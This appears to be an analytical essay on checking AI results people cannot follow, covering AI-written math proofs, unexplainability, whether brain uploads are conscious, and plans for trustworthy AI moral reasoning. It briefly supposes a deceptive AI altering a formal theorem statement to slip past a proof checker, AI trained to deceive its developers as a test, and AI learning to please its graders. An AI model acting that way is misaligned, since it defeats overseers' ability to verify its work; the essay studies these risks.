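On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, under the heading "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors and promised to correct them quickly.

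About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. All ten results that OpenAI had published in August came with formal proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) says it is not qualified to judge those results and discusses only how they are guaranteed, which is a sensible division for most readers.

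Some mathematicians were excited before anyone could have studied the proofs in detail. According to one manuscript, the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows no faster than about n^2.25. The previous record was about n^2.37. Steven Strogatz called the result amazing and compared it to a record-breaking long jump. He understood the claim well enough to see its importance without needing to follow the proof.

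Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), an overview from late November, collects more mixed verdicts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found the papers he looked at better at citing other people's work, and Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the beginning of a new era.

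Thezvi argues that the model must be good at checking its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. The lack of known mistakes is some evidence, but it is weaker for a manuscript that hardly anyone can read. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures, and knowing more about them would help. Suppose a model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems and also writes convincing but wrong proofs for 1% of the other 3,600. Then 36 of its 436 apparent successes, or 8%, are wrong. If the rate is 5% instead, 180 of 580 are wrong, or 31%. The published proofs alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

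The prompt may have made false proofs more likely. As quoted by thezvi, it included an instruction to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". That discourages a model from admitting that it has no proof, much as tests discourage "I don't know" by giving it no credit. This matters little for a result with a Lean proof if the formal statement is right, because the kernel rejects a false proof however convincing it looks.

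OpenAI has given outsiders less to check in its latest claim. On 26 October it said its model had proved part of another Clay Institute prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

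### Whether some explanations must be beyond people

Somebody might still be able to follow a proof that nobody has followed yet, given enough time and a better explanation. But Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of a superintelligent system will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

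His example is a neural network that decides on mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. Naming the two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have reversed the decision. This is a real difficulty, but there are other kinds of explanation. The bank could tell an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if she had earned £3,000 more, and could confirm this by running the network again with the higher income. This explanation is incomplete but accurate, and she can use it. If an explanation had to include every contributing factor, people could hardly explain any of their own decisions.

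Yampolskiy supports his conclusion with a theorem about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings (counting the empty one), so no lossless method can shorten every N-bit string. He reasons that an explanation has to be shorter than the full record of the system and its data, and that some records therefore have no complete explanation.

The theorem is correct, but it is about the length of records, which is a poor guide to comprehension. Something with no short explanation may still be comprehensible. A random ten-digit phone number has no shorter description, yet anybody can understand it, dial it and recognise a wrong digit. "She could have forced mate in four" is short, but the child still can't use it. An explanation of one decision can also leave out most of the system that made it, just as 7 × 13 proves that 91 is not prime without describing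 the calculator that found the factors.

Yampolskiy also compares people with simple kinds of *automata*, the abstract machines that computer scientists use to classify problems. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it can't reliably decide whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. If it has five states, at least two of the six counts from zero to five opening brackets must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are two and five. It then treats both cases alike, so if it correctly accepts two closing brackets after two opening ones, it also accepts two after five. A machine with a stack to store the brackets can solve this problem, but not some harder ones. Yampolskiy thinks people will fail to comprehend some of a superintelligent system's explanations for a similar reason, since human short-term memory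 holds about seven items and a machine's might hold a trillion.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person with a pencil can keep a tally of the brackets. The theorem also concerns rows of unlimited length, whereas any real machine has finite memory and will fail on rows that are long enough. Yampolskiy accepts much of this, writing that people are not in the same class as such systems "in practice", even if they would be with infinite time. The difference between two finite reasoners is therefore one of size, possibly enormous, rather than the difference in kind that the theorem establishes.

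Yampolskiy's last mathematical argument uses Gödel's theorem that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given system of axioms. He matches decisions with true statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve meaning. This undermines the inference, because he could equally match every decision with a statement that has a proof. If a program returned a decision, the record of its run proves that it did so. There may be no proof that the decision was the *best* one, but then the superintelligent system may have no proof either.

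None of this makes it likely that people will be able to follow everything. A superintelligent system could easily produce proofs too long for anyone to read, since Appel and Haken did so in 1976. People can sometimes shorten such a proof or divide the work of following it among a group. In 1997 four mathematicians reduced the list of arrangements for the four colour theorem to 633, though they still needed a computer to check them. But some long proofs may have no version that people could learn. Yampolskiy's arguments make it plausible that people will be unable to understand some explanations in practice, but they don't show that any explanation must be impossible for people to understand in principle.

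He also warns that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations won't notice if a system begins to mislead them. A proof assistant protects them against false proofs, so a deceptive system would do better to tamper with the statement being proved, for instance by replacing "and" with "if ... then" somewhere in 4,000 lines of definitions.

### What people must settle before a check

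Checking a result without following it requires a precise statement and an agreed standard for deciding whether the statement is true. Chess has both, since the players agree on the position and on what counts as mate. Most of mathematics does too, since people who disagree about which axioms to adopt can still agree on what follows from them. Having both does not guarantee an answer, however. The scientists testing the aliens' box may never find a proof that a certain program never stops, even though the claim is precise.

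Lean can't settle questions that nobody has defined precisely enough, such as whether a theorem is important, whether a proof explains why the theorem is true, whether a law is fair, or whether an AI's plan is safe. An engineer could define "safe" in Lean and prove that a plan satisfies the definition, but people would then have to ask whether the definition covered everything they cared about.

Questions about consciousness and morality also lack an agreed standard. A philosopher could take as axioms that causing needless suffering is wrong and that eating meat causes needless suffering, then prove in a few lines of Lean that eating meat is wrong. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, but anyone who disagreed with the conclusion would reject one of the axioms.

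## Whether a computer copy of a person would be conscious

A proof assistant cannot determine who is *conscious*, meaning who has experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red, but a practical decision may depend on the answer. Suppose people ask an AI to benefit them, and it offers to move everyone into computers. It would scan each brain in enough detail to reproduce how the cells affect one another, run the result as a program and discard the body. The copies would remember their childhoods, recognise their friends and live for a thousand years without illness. If the copies would not be conscious, accepting the offer would kill everyone and leave only programs that talk like them. If they would be, accepting may benefit people greatly, though one could still ask whether the copies are the same people or new ones with the same memories.

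Talking to a copy would not reveal whether it is conscious. The program reproduces whatever the brain did to produce speech, so the copy will say "I feel fine" whether or not it feels anything. Since that answer is equally likely either way, Bayes' rule implies that someone who begins 60% confident that copies are conscious should still be 60% confident after a year of conversation. Running a copy of a volunteer for a week and then writing its memories into her brain wouldn't help either. She would remember having been conscious in the computer whether or not the copy was, because it would have stored the same memories in both cases.

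A common argument that copies would be conscious is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's brain cells one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The patient never reports any change, and it would be strange if his experience had faded without his noticing. This is a serious reason to expect copies to be conscious. But the chips guarantee that he will report no change even if his experience does fade, so the argument depends on how strange it seems that experience could fade unnoticed.

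### Why people may never find the explanation

Knowing which property of the brain makes it conscious would help us judge whether a computer copy would be conscious. A copy keeps the pattern of cause and effect among the brain's cells but loses the cells and their chemistry. If the property belongs to the pattern, the copy has it too. McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) that people can never identify this property, which he calls P.

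He begins by assuming that P exists and is natural, because brains cause experiences and he rejects miracles. Life arose from lifeless matter in some way that science could in principle explain, and he thinks the same must be true of consciousness.

People can look for P in two ways. One is introspection, or attending to their own experiences. A person can learn by introspection that her tooth hurts, but not how the pain depends on her brain. She can't learn that by analysing the concept of pain either, just as nobody could discover how life began by thinking about the word "life".

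The other way is to study the brain. The senses present things in space, so scientists who look at a brain see shapes, positions and movements. McGinn invites readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would explain why it has experiences, and predicts they will fail. He concludes that people could not perceive P.

Scientists often infer things they can't perceive, but McGinn thinks they won't find P this way. People formed the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of objects they could see, and smaller versions of the brain's parts would explain consciousness no better than the parts do. More generally, he thinks physical observations only need physical explanations. A scientist who recorded every event in a brain could explain all her records without mentioning experience, so she would have no need to infer P.

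If both ways fail, people cannot grasp P, but P need not be complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language, so McGinn suspects that its explanation is simpler than many that people have already understood.

Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, objects that McGinn's argument undermines its own starting point. If nothing spatial can explain consciousness and P does explain it, then P isn't spatial. But Descartes also held that nothing spatial could explain consciousness, and McGinn classes Descartes's theory as supernatural. Demircioğlu grants that the objection would fail if P were spatial and people merely had to think of it as non-spatial. But that would weaken the case for closure, because scientists might then be able to find P and only feel dissatisfied with it. Vlerick and Boudry call this psychological closure, and it wouldn't stop anyone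 from checking whether a copy has P.

Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, accuses McGinn of offering an intuition in place of an argument and of relying on a naive empiricism. The second charge is partly fair, because McGinn considers introspection and brain research separately. Neuroscientists combine them by asking volunteers what they feel while recording their brains, and a theory that explained why the reports match the recordings might need P. McGinn says that people can understand a connection between two things they learn about through different faculties, so he needs a further reason why the combined evidence could never lead them to P.

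Another of his arguments avoids this difficulty. Humans can't grasp what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. A theory explaining how the bat's brain produces that experience would have to refer to that experience, so humans couldn't fully understand the theory. This matters less for people deciding whether a copy is conscious, since the experiences in question are human ones, but it could matter a great deal for an AI.

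### Whether another kind of mind could find it

McGinn leaves open whether the problem is beyond every possible mind or only beyond minds like ours. He says more intelligence would not be enough, because even descendants with much larger brains would fail if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. A mind that thought about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers might find the answer easily, because mathematical concepts seem to come from neither source. But people already have mathematical concepts, so it is unclear why they couldn't use some of them to understand the brain.

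An AI that learned from cameras and human writing differs from the mind McGinn describes, because its words for experiences come from people who used introspection and its information about brains comes from instruments that people built. If it is conscious in some unfamiliar way, it may understand human experience no better than humans understand a bat's. If it isn't conscious, it may not recognize the problem. McGinn says in a footnote that a creature without consciousness would not properly appreciate it.

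Mitchell Porter (2012), in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this could be dangerous. He considers an AI that learns by finding the smallest *state machine* (a description of things that have states and how those states cause one another) that could have produced its data. Suppose the AI watches a man touch a hot stove. It might model the damage to his skin as causing state Y in his brain, which makes him pull his hand away and shout. The model could predict his behaviour perfectly without including the fact that Y hurts. Someone would have to tell the AI that Y is pain, and Porter thinks that even then it wouldn't really know what the word meant.

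With that label, the AI might still reason about experiences no human has had. Porter gives the example of "meta-meta-pain", which nobody has felt but someone could define by combining simpler ideas. The AI might correctly work out which machines would feel it, although neither the AI nor its designers would know what the feeling was like.

Porter is especially worried that designers will build in a false theory of mind. Experiments can expose a false theory of physics, but a false theory of consciousness might predict every experiment correctly. An AI with such a theory could misread "benefit people" by assuming that people are a certain kind of computation, and it could then, with the best intentions, copy everyone.

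In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky replied that Porter was making a category error, like calling a circuit design incomplete because it doesn't mention the components of a computer program. The program is what the circuits are doing, described at another level. In the same way, pain may be state Y, in which case the model leaves nothing out. Another commenter asked how people recognise conscious beings if not with their ordinary senses. Porter answered that people assume beings who resemble them outwardly also resemble them inwardly. He added that an AI could compare others with a model human, but hard cases would require something better. A computer copy is a very hard case because it resembles a person in conversation and in little else.

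Porter also accepts that a computer could simulate the processes behind human thought. A simulated Porter would therefore write the same post, including the claim that state machines leave something out. Porter could say that his own words come from experience and the simulation's from a calculation that imitates it, but nobody reading the two posts could tell which was which. So an AI's objection that a theory of consciousness is incomplete does not show that the AI has noticed something about its own experience.

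### Mary and the missing evidence

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts were not all the facts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer uses Mary to describe a possible AI that understands physics and neuroscience far better than people do but does not know what it is like to be human.

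With Mary's help, the worry about copying can be stated as an argument:

- The AI knows every physical fact about brains and about the computers that would run the copies.
- There are further facts about experience, and nobody can deduce them from the physical ones.
- Only a being that has had experiences can know those further facts.
- To know whether the copies are conscious, one has to know some of them.

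If all four claims are true, the AI can't know whether copying is safe, and it may not realise this. Mary, by contrast, has seen grey and felt pain, so she knows that experiences exist and can say in advance that she doesn't know what red looks like. An AI that had never experienced anything would have no example from which to infer that its physical description was incomplete.

The fourth claim is the weakest. Mary learns what an experience is like, whereas the people deciding about copies need to know whether the copies have any experiences at all. Having experiences doesn't help much with that question. Someone who feels pain can reject any theory that implies nobody feels anything. But her experience gives her no reason to prefer the theory that consciousness depends on the pattern of cause and effect in the brain over the theory that it depends on living cells, or the reverse. She has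 both the pattern and the cells, so both theories predict that she is conscious. Conscious designers could catch some mistakes that the AI would miss, but they would be no better at telling whether the copies were conscious.

The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis rejected Jackson's conclusion. They said that Mary learns no new fact when she sees red, but gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise it. Similarly, somebody who has read everything about bicycles gains only a skill when they learn to ride one. If Nemirow and Lewis are right, an AI without experience may lack these abilities but still know every fact about who is conscious, just as a person who can't ride a bicycle can tell who can.

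This reply is not entirely convincing. While Mary looks at a particular shade of red, she knows exactly what it looks like, but an hour later she may be unable to imagine it or to tell it from a slightly darker one, so her knowledge doesn't seem to consist of those abilities. If someone shows her a tomato dyed blue and says it is red, she will also come to believe something false about how red looks, and an ability can't be false. A third view is that Mary comes to understand a fact she already knew through a new concept, as people did when they discovered that the morning star was the evening star. If so, an AI might know the relevant fact without connecting it to what people mean by "experience".

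Even if the ability reply succeeds, the AI can't use it to decide what to do. The reply implies that physical facts are enough to make something conscious, but not which ones. The AI could know everything about the copies' hardware and software and still wrongly believe that consciousness depends on the pattern alone.

### Human testimony and conscious machines

A language model has one advantage over the AI that worried Porter, because it learns from text in which people describe their experiences and argue about Mary. Someone blind from birth can learn from sighted people that orange looks more like red than like blue. Similarly, a model can learn from people's descriptions that they think pain involves more than pulling one's hand away. If it treats this testimony as evidence, it has a reason to doubt any theory that leaves out the feeling.

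But people disagree about copies, and those who wrote the text had never encountered one. A more capable system might also decide that the testimony is mistaken. Conitzer mentions the problem of an AI that must serve people who care what happens to ghosts, after it has realised that ghosts don't exist. An AI could similarly conclude that experience doesn't exist, and then do what it thought people would want if they stopped believing in experience.

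Alternatively, designers could build a conscious system to investigate the question. To know they had succeeded, they would already need to know which machines are conscious, which is what they wanted the system to find out. If they succeeded by luck with a program on ordinary computer chips, the program would have excellent evidence that chips can support experience, though it might still wonder whether they can support human experience. But an unconscious system trained on the same text could make the same claim, so the program could not pass its evidence on to people, and its designers would have no way to confirm what it knew.

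In his comment on Porter's post, Yudkowsky was also sceptical of any plan to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its designers can't answer. Such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and more computing power doesn't supply one. He compared these plans to a claim that somebody had written a program to solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of computing time.

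### When "person" means two things

Even an AI with a correct theory of consciousness would have to decide how its instructions apply to copies. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses this problem. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world consists of, and the agent faces an *ontological crisis* if it adopts a new ontology in which its goal is no longer well defined. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

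De Blanc suggests matching each state in the new model with the old states it most resembles. The value of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states o, of φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

where φ(o | s) is the share of s that the mapping assigns to o. He chooses the shares so that each model predicts events in the other as well as possible, and so that both predict similar readings from the agent's sensors.

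He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's first model of the corridor has four squares, and its new model has five. The program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares, with shares of 0.503 and 0.496. This division didn't affect the agent's behavior because the goal concerned only the end. But if the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the agent would have valued the new middle square at 0.503, or about half a success, even though the goal didn't define partial success.

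The word "person" could divide in a similar way. Until now, every person has had both a living brain and the pattern of cause and effect that runs in it, so nobody giving instructions had to say which one counted. Suppose that 8 billion people each have 50 years left, that their copies would last 1,000 years, and that the AI's goal is to maximise the total number of years people live:

| | Only living brains count | The pattern is enough |
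|---|---|---|
| Leave people as they are | 400 billion years | 400 billion years |
| Copy everyone and discard the bodies | 0 | 8,000 billion years |

If a year of a copy's life counts as a fraction w of a person's year, copying is worth 8,000w billion years, which is better than leaving people alone if w is above 0.05. An AI that split the meaning of "person" equally between the brain and the pattern would set w at 0.5 and copy everyone. If the copies could last a million years, any w above 1 in 20,000 would be enough. The promise of long enough lives can therefore outweigh almost any doubt about whether copies count, as in the case of the stranger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

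De Blanc's method bases the weight in such a mapping only on how states lead to other states and what the agent's sensors detect, so the weight is not the probability that copies are conscious. If the AI mostly observes people by talking to them, a copy will match its old idea of a person very well. If the AI also measures body heat, the match will be worse. Adding a thermometer could therefore change how much the AI values a copy's life, even though the readings give it no information about whether the copy is conscious.

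De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes others will find better ones. He also considers defining the goal by what the agent perceives, since the possible perceptions stay the same when its ontology changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world itself, and the agent might manipulate the signals meant to represent it. In the copying case, an AI that maximised reports of happiness could get them from the copies.

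### Ants giving instructions to humans

People can state the choice between staying alive and becoming a copy, but Conitzer is interested in options humans could not have thought of. No human can give an example of one, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and he writes seven short memoirs by these humans.

In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ants' colonies just to kill them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an ant with a fungal infection away from its colony, but they aren't allowed to develop a drug against the fungus, so many colonies collapse. In a third, the humans must never change the ant hill. They colonise other planets to protect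 the ants, who have to stay on Earth.

In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at near light speed to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact about what the ants would want, because ants that understood these options would no longer be much like ants.

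The same rules would cause problems in the copying case. An AI that took only familiar actions would not copy anyone, but it might withhold a cure that worked in an unfamiliar way. An AI that treated the human body as sacred would let everyone die at the usual age, even if copying could have saved them. An AI that tried to work out what people would want if they understood consciousness might be working out what minds very different from human ones would want, especially if McGinn is right that people can't understand the explanation of consciousness.

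The comparison with ants is too pessimistic in one respect. Unlike ants, people can give general instructions that cover options nobody has thought of, such as "If our words don't clearly fit a choice, tell us before you act." Conitzer accepts that language and culture may allow people to go on learning, but he sees no reason to be confident that they could eventually understand everything important. An AI might follow such an instruction faithfully and still be unable to explain the choice.

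### Keeping the choice reversible

To flag the problem properly, an AI would have to report that rival theories of consciousness predict the same behaviour from the copies, so watching the copies could never show that its own theory was wrong. It would also have to point out that "person" could mean two different things and ask which one people intended. Saying only that consciousness is mysterious would not be enough, because a language model could repeat that from its training text. The AI should not treat the length of the copies' lives as a reason to stop asking.

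It should also avoid actions that nobody could undo, such as discarding people's bodies. Keeping the originals alive while the copies run is safer, but the copies will say that they are conscious and want to continue. If they are right, erasing them would be killing them, and if they are wrong, people might spend enormous resources looking after programs that feel nothing.

If the AI can scan people without harming them, it could store the scans without running them. People would live out their ordinary lives, and somebody could start the copies later if better evidence appeared about whether they would be conscious. People would lose little by waiting if the scans lasted, but the better evidence might never come. Someone about to die might reasonably choose to be copied anyway, since she would have little to lose unless the copy suffered.

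Designers could test some of this in advance. They could tell a warehouse AI to protect "the stock" and let it discover that the records no longer match the boxes. A good system would ask whether to protect the boxes or the records. In that test, the AI could detect the mismatch. An AI that offered to copy people could likewise detect that a copy had no living brain, but it would have no instrument for detecting whether anything else was missing.

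## Plans to make AI reliable on moral questions nobody can check

People could agree that computer copies of people would be conscious and still disagree about whether to make any. Suppose an AI that has solved hard problems in physics and medicine reports that making them would be wrong, even if the copies were happy and nobody had to give up their body. The designers can follow any single page of its 900-page argument and find no mistake, but they can't keep the whole argument in mind. Before they can test the conclusion, they have to ask what would make it correct.

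*Moral realists* think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, just as 91 is divisible by 7. If they are right, the AI may have discovered something that everybody alive gets wrong. Other philosophers tie morality to *idealised attitudes*. On one view, making copies is wrong if people would object to it after learning all the relevant facts and thinking as well as anyone could, so the AI's report is a prediction about people. Stricter *anti-realists* say there is no fact for the AI to discover or predict. On their view, the AI could still go wrong by misdescribing the copies, contradicting itself or ignoring something people care about, but two AIs that avoided all these mistakes could disagree about the copies without either being wrong.

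In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, considers several ways to build an AI whose moral conclusions would deserve trust. He gives odds of "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. This is his personal judgement rather than a calculation, and he doesn't say when it might happen. He thinks AIs will probably at least come closer to the right answers than people do.

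He also thinks an AI would have an easier job if morality depends on idealised attitudes, because one can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. This is possible only in principle, since nobody can make people think perfectly for a thousand years and then ask them. A commenter on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) compares such reflection to factorising a number with about 600 digits. A man finds the factors 2 and 7, searches for another hundred years and decides that he has finished. A friend tells him about a further factor, which he confirms by division. The friend then hypnotises him into believing that the complete answer is 2 × 2. Designers who came to accept the 900 pages would want to know whether they had been corrected, as the man was the first time, or manipulated, as he was the second.

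Another commenter replied that a number has its factors whether or not anybody looks for them, whereas on the idealised view the process of reflection settles the answer. That is fair, but it means somebody must choose the process before the AI can use it. People who read the same books in different orders might disagree about copies.

### Competence as a by-product

Perhaps any superintelligent system will be good at moral philosophy, so designers need no special plan. Bentham's Bulldog compares this with human evolution. Evolution didn't select people for solving philosophical puzzles, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which they used to do philosophy. People also know things they can't check. For example, he is sure that stars still exist after they move permanently out of sight, and that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished.

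A reader of the essay on Forethought's site objected that people believe in the unseen stars because of physics that is supported by a great deal of evidence. In that physics, the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast things recede and how fast light travels, so nothing happens to a star when it crosses the edge. The reader seems right about the stars, and this weakens the comparison with morality, because no moral theory has been tested well enough to extend to unseen cases the way people extend physics.

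Bentham's Bulldog himself raises the further problem that reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another, in which case an AI with the wrong starting points will remain wrong. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared language models with physicists and philosophers on scientific realism, the question of how science relates to reality. The models' views were significantly more coherent than the people's. Greater coherence might reflect clearer thinking, but it wouldn't show that the models were closer to the truth, since two coherent sets of beliefs can contradict each other.

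Most tests of moral reasoning measure which values a model expresses. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether twelve models can reason step by step from a moral principle to a verdict about a particular situation. Someone who supplies the principle can judge whether the model applied it properly. But a model could apply a principle perfectly and still be unable to judge whether the principle is good.

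There is some evidence that technical skill doesn't automatically bring good judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents produced two research papers, which were reviewed by researchers who had written papers on the same topics. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "proof by example". Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers were judging rivals to their own work. Still, computers can check much of such research, so it should be easier for an AI than ethics.

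Bentham's Bulldog puts current models above most undergraduates in philosophy and below doctoral students. He expects later models to at least resemble extremely sharp human philosophers. They would make sensible advisers, but human philosophers haven't agreed on the hardest moral questions, and he doesn't expect these AIs to agree either.

### Letting each generation judge the next

His next proposal is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and developers use the grades to produce AIs that reason somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works if a judge can recognise philosophy better than its own. He thinks people can, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, was very good than to write philosophy as well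 as he did.

A reader on Forethought's site said this was not at all obvious. Parfit is an easy example partly because other experts have spent decades discussing his work, whereas the philosophers on the ladder would have to judge something new. AlphaZero also improved by competing with versions of itself, but the rules of chess determined who had won. On the ladder, the only evidence that one AI reasons better than another is a less able judge's opinion.

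Human judges may already have trouble assessing AI's answers to philosophical questions. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports on philosophers who rated anonymous answers from an AI and from human experts every year. The AI's ratings rose until they exceeded the experts', but in interviews the philosophers grew more sceptical that AI could genuinely think. They may have been prejudiced in the interviews, or their ratings may have rewarded good writing.

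An older result supports the second explanation. GPT-3 could imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett well enough to convince many readers, though *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that professionals detected some differences. GPT-3 reasoned poorly by current standards, so sounding like a philosopher is poor evidence of being a good one. Philosophers still disagree about this. A commenter quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) disputes Eric Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts "think differently and better" than language models.

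The ladder also needs AIs that can judge arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found that newer and larger models generally did this better than older and smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 3. Prompts with worked examples prevented only some of the models' failures. These results are encouraging for the lower rungs, where people can still compare the AI's ratings with their own.

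Small faults could accumulate as each generation of AI judges the next. If each generation has a 95% chance of judging well, and nobody corrects bad judgements, the chance that twenty generations in a row judge well is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Later generations might catch some mistakes, but not if they had learned to see them as good philosophy. In an interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires. He and Adelstein also discussed how rejecting moral reasoning that looks weird to people could lock in something mediocre. For example, judges in 1700 might have given low marks to a good argument for letting women vote because the conclusion seemed absurd.

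An AI trained on such grades might learn to produce whatever philosophers admire. It would then be answering "What would a good philosopher say about copies?" instead of "Is it wrong to make copies?", and its grades would keep improving. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that skill may not determine the answer. An ideal follower of Immanuel Kant, who based morality on duties, might reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, and still disagree about copies.

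### Learning the rules of good reasoning elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog is most hopeful about a plan from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One system might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. Developers would find out which system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it the moral questions whose answers nobody can check.

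In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman described rules of reasoning that could make an AI's answers more reliable. Some come from science. Perhaps only half of the studies in leading journals give the same result when repeated, because researchers can choose an analysis after seeing the data. Some journals now accept a study before the researchers collect any data and promise to publish it whatever it finds. According to Shulman, these results hold up about as often as they should. Another rule is to reconsider a political argument with the two sides swapped. Developers could measure how much each rule improves an AI's answers.

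He says the rules should be few and simple, because a long enough list could just contain the answers. He also proposes that developers train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it can no longer do so. To test whether the rules work on very hard questions, developers could give an AI only what people knew in 1900 and see whether it predicts quantum mechanics.

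Such tests are hard to repeat. Correcting an AI's predictions about quantum mechanics also teaches it something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so the second question is no longer an independent test. Shulman points out that there is only one history of physics, whereas an AI could practise on the love lives of 100 million people, which are largely independent of one another.

Even a perfect record might not settle a moral question. Suppose one system gets 91% of 1,000 test questions right and another gets 90%, and they disagree about making copies. If their mistakes are independent, chance alone would often produce a gap that small. The same gap over a million questions would show that the first system was better at prediction. But it might be better because it has a stronger preference for simple theories, and nobody knows whether the moral truth is simple. Bentham's Bulldog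 accepts that a preference that works well in physics could be wrong in ethics, where reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

A reader on Forethought's site suggested looking for such differences and adjusting for them, instead of carrying the winning rules over unchanged. The author replied that developers could also test the systems on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The reader thought this left out something important, because people can also ask whether an AI's basic rules are plausible in themselves. Somebody also has to decide which answers count as correct before the test can be used. Few people would object if the designers marked "torture for fun is wrong" as correct, but that answer wouldn't help them much with questions about copies.

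The plan is more convincing for moral disputes that depend on factual mistakes. Shulman recalls the argument that women should be barred from a profession because they didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, the ban would be unnecessary. Opponents of women's rights also made false predictions about how society would suffer. An AI with a good record on facts could have exposed these mistakes without taking a position on what makes an action right. It could also check every factual claim in the 900 pages about how copies would live, and the designers could trust those parts more than the rest.

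### What agreement is worth

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several of these methods and trusting the AIs where they agree. This helps less if the AIs make the same mistakes.

Suppose three AI advisers each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. When all three agree, they are therefore right 51.2/(51.2 + 0.8), or 98.5%, of the time.

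Now suppose a shared error misleads all three advisers on 15% of questions. To be right 80% of the time overall, each adviser must be right on 0.80/0.85 = 94.1% of the other questions. If their errors on those questions are independent, all three are right on 0.85 × 0.941³ = 70.9% of all questions. All three are wrong on just over 15%, nearly always because of the shared error.

| | Independent errors | Shared error 15% of the time |
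|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 70.9% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| They disagree | 48.0% | 14.1% |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 98.5% | 82.5% |

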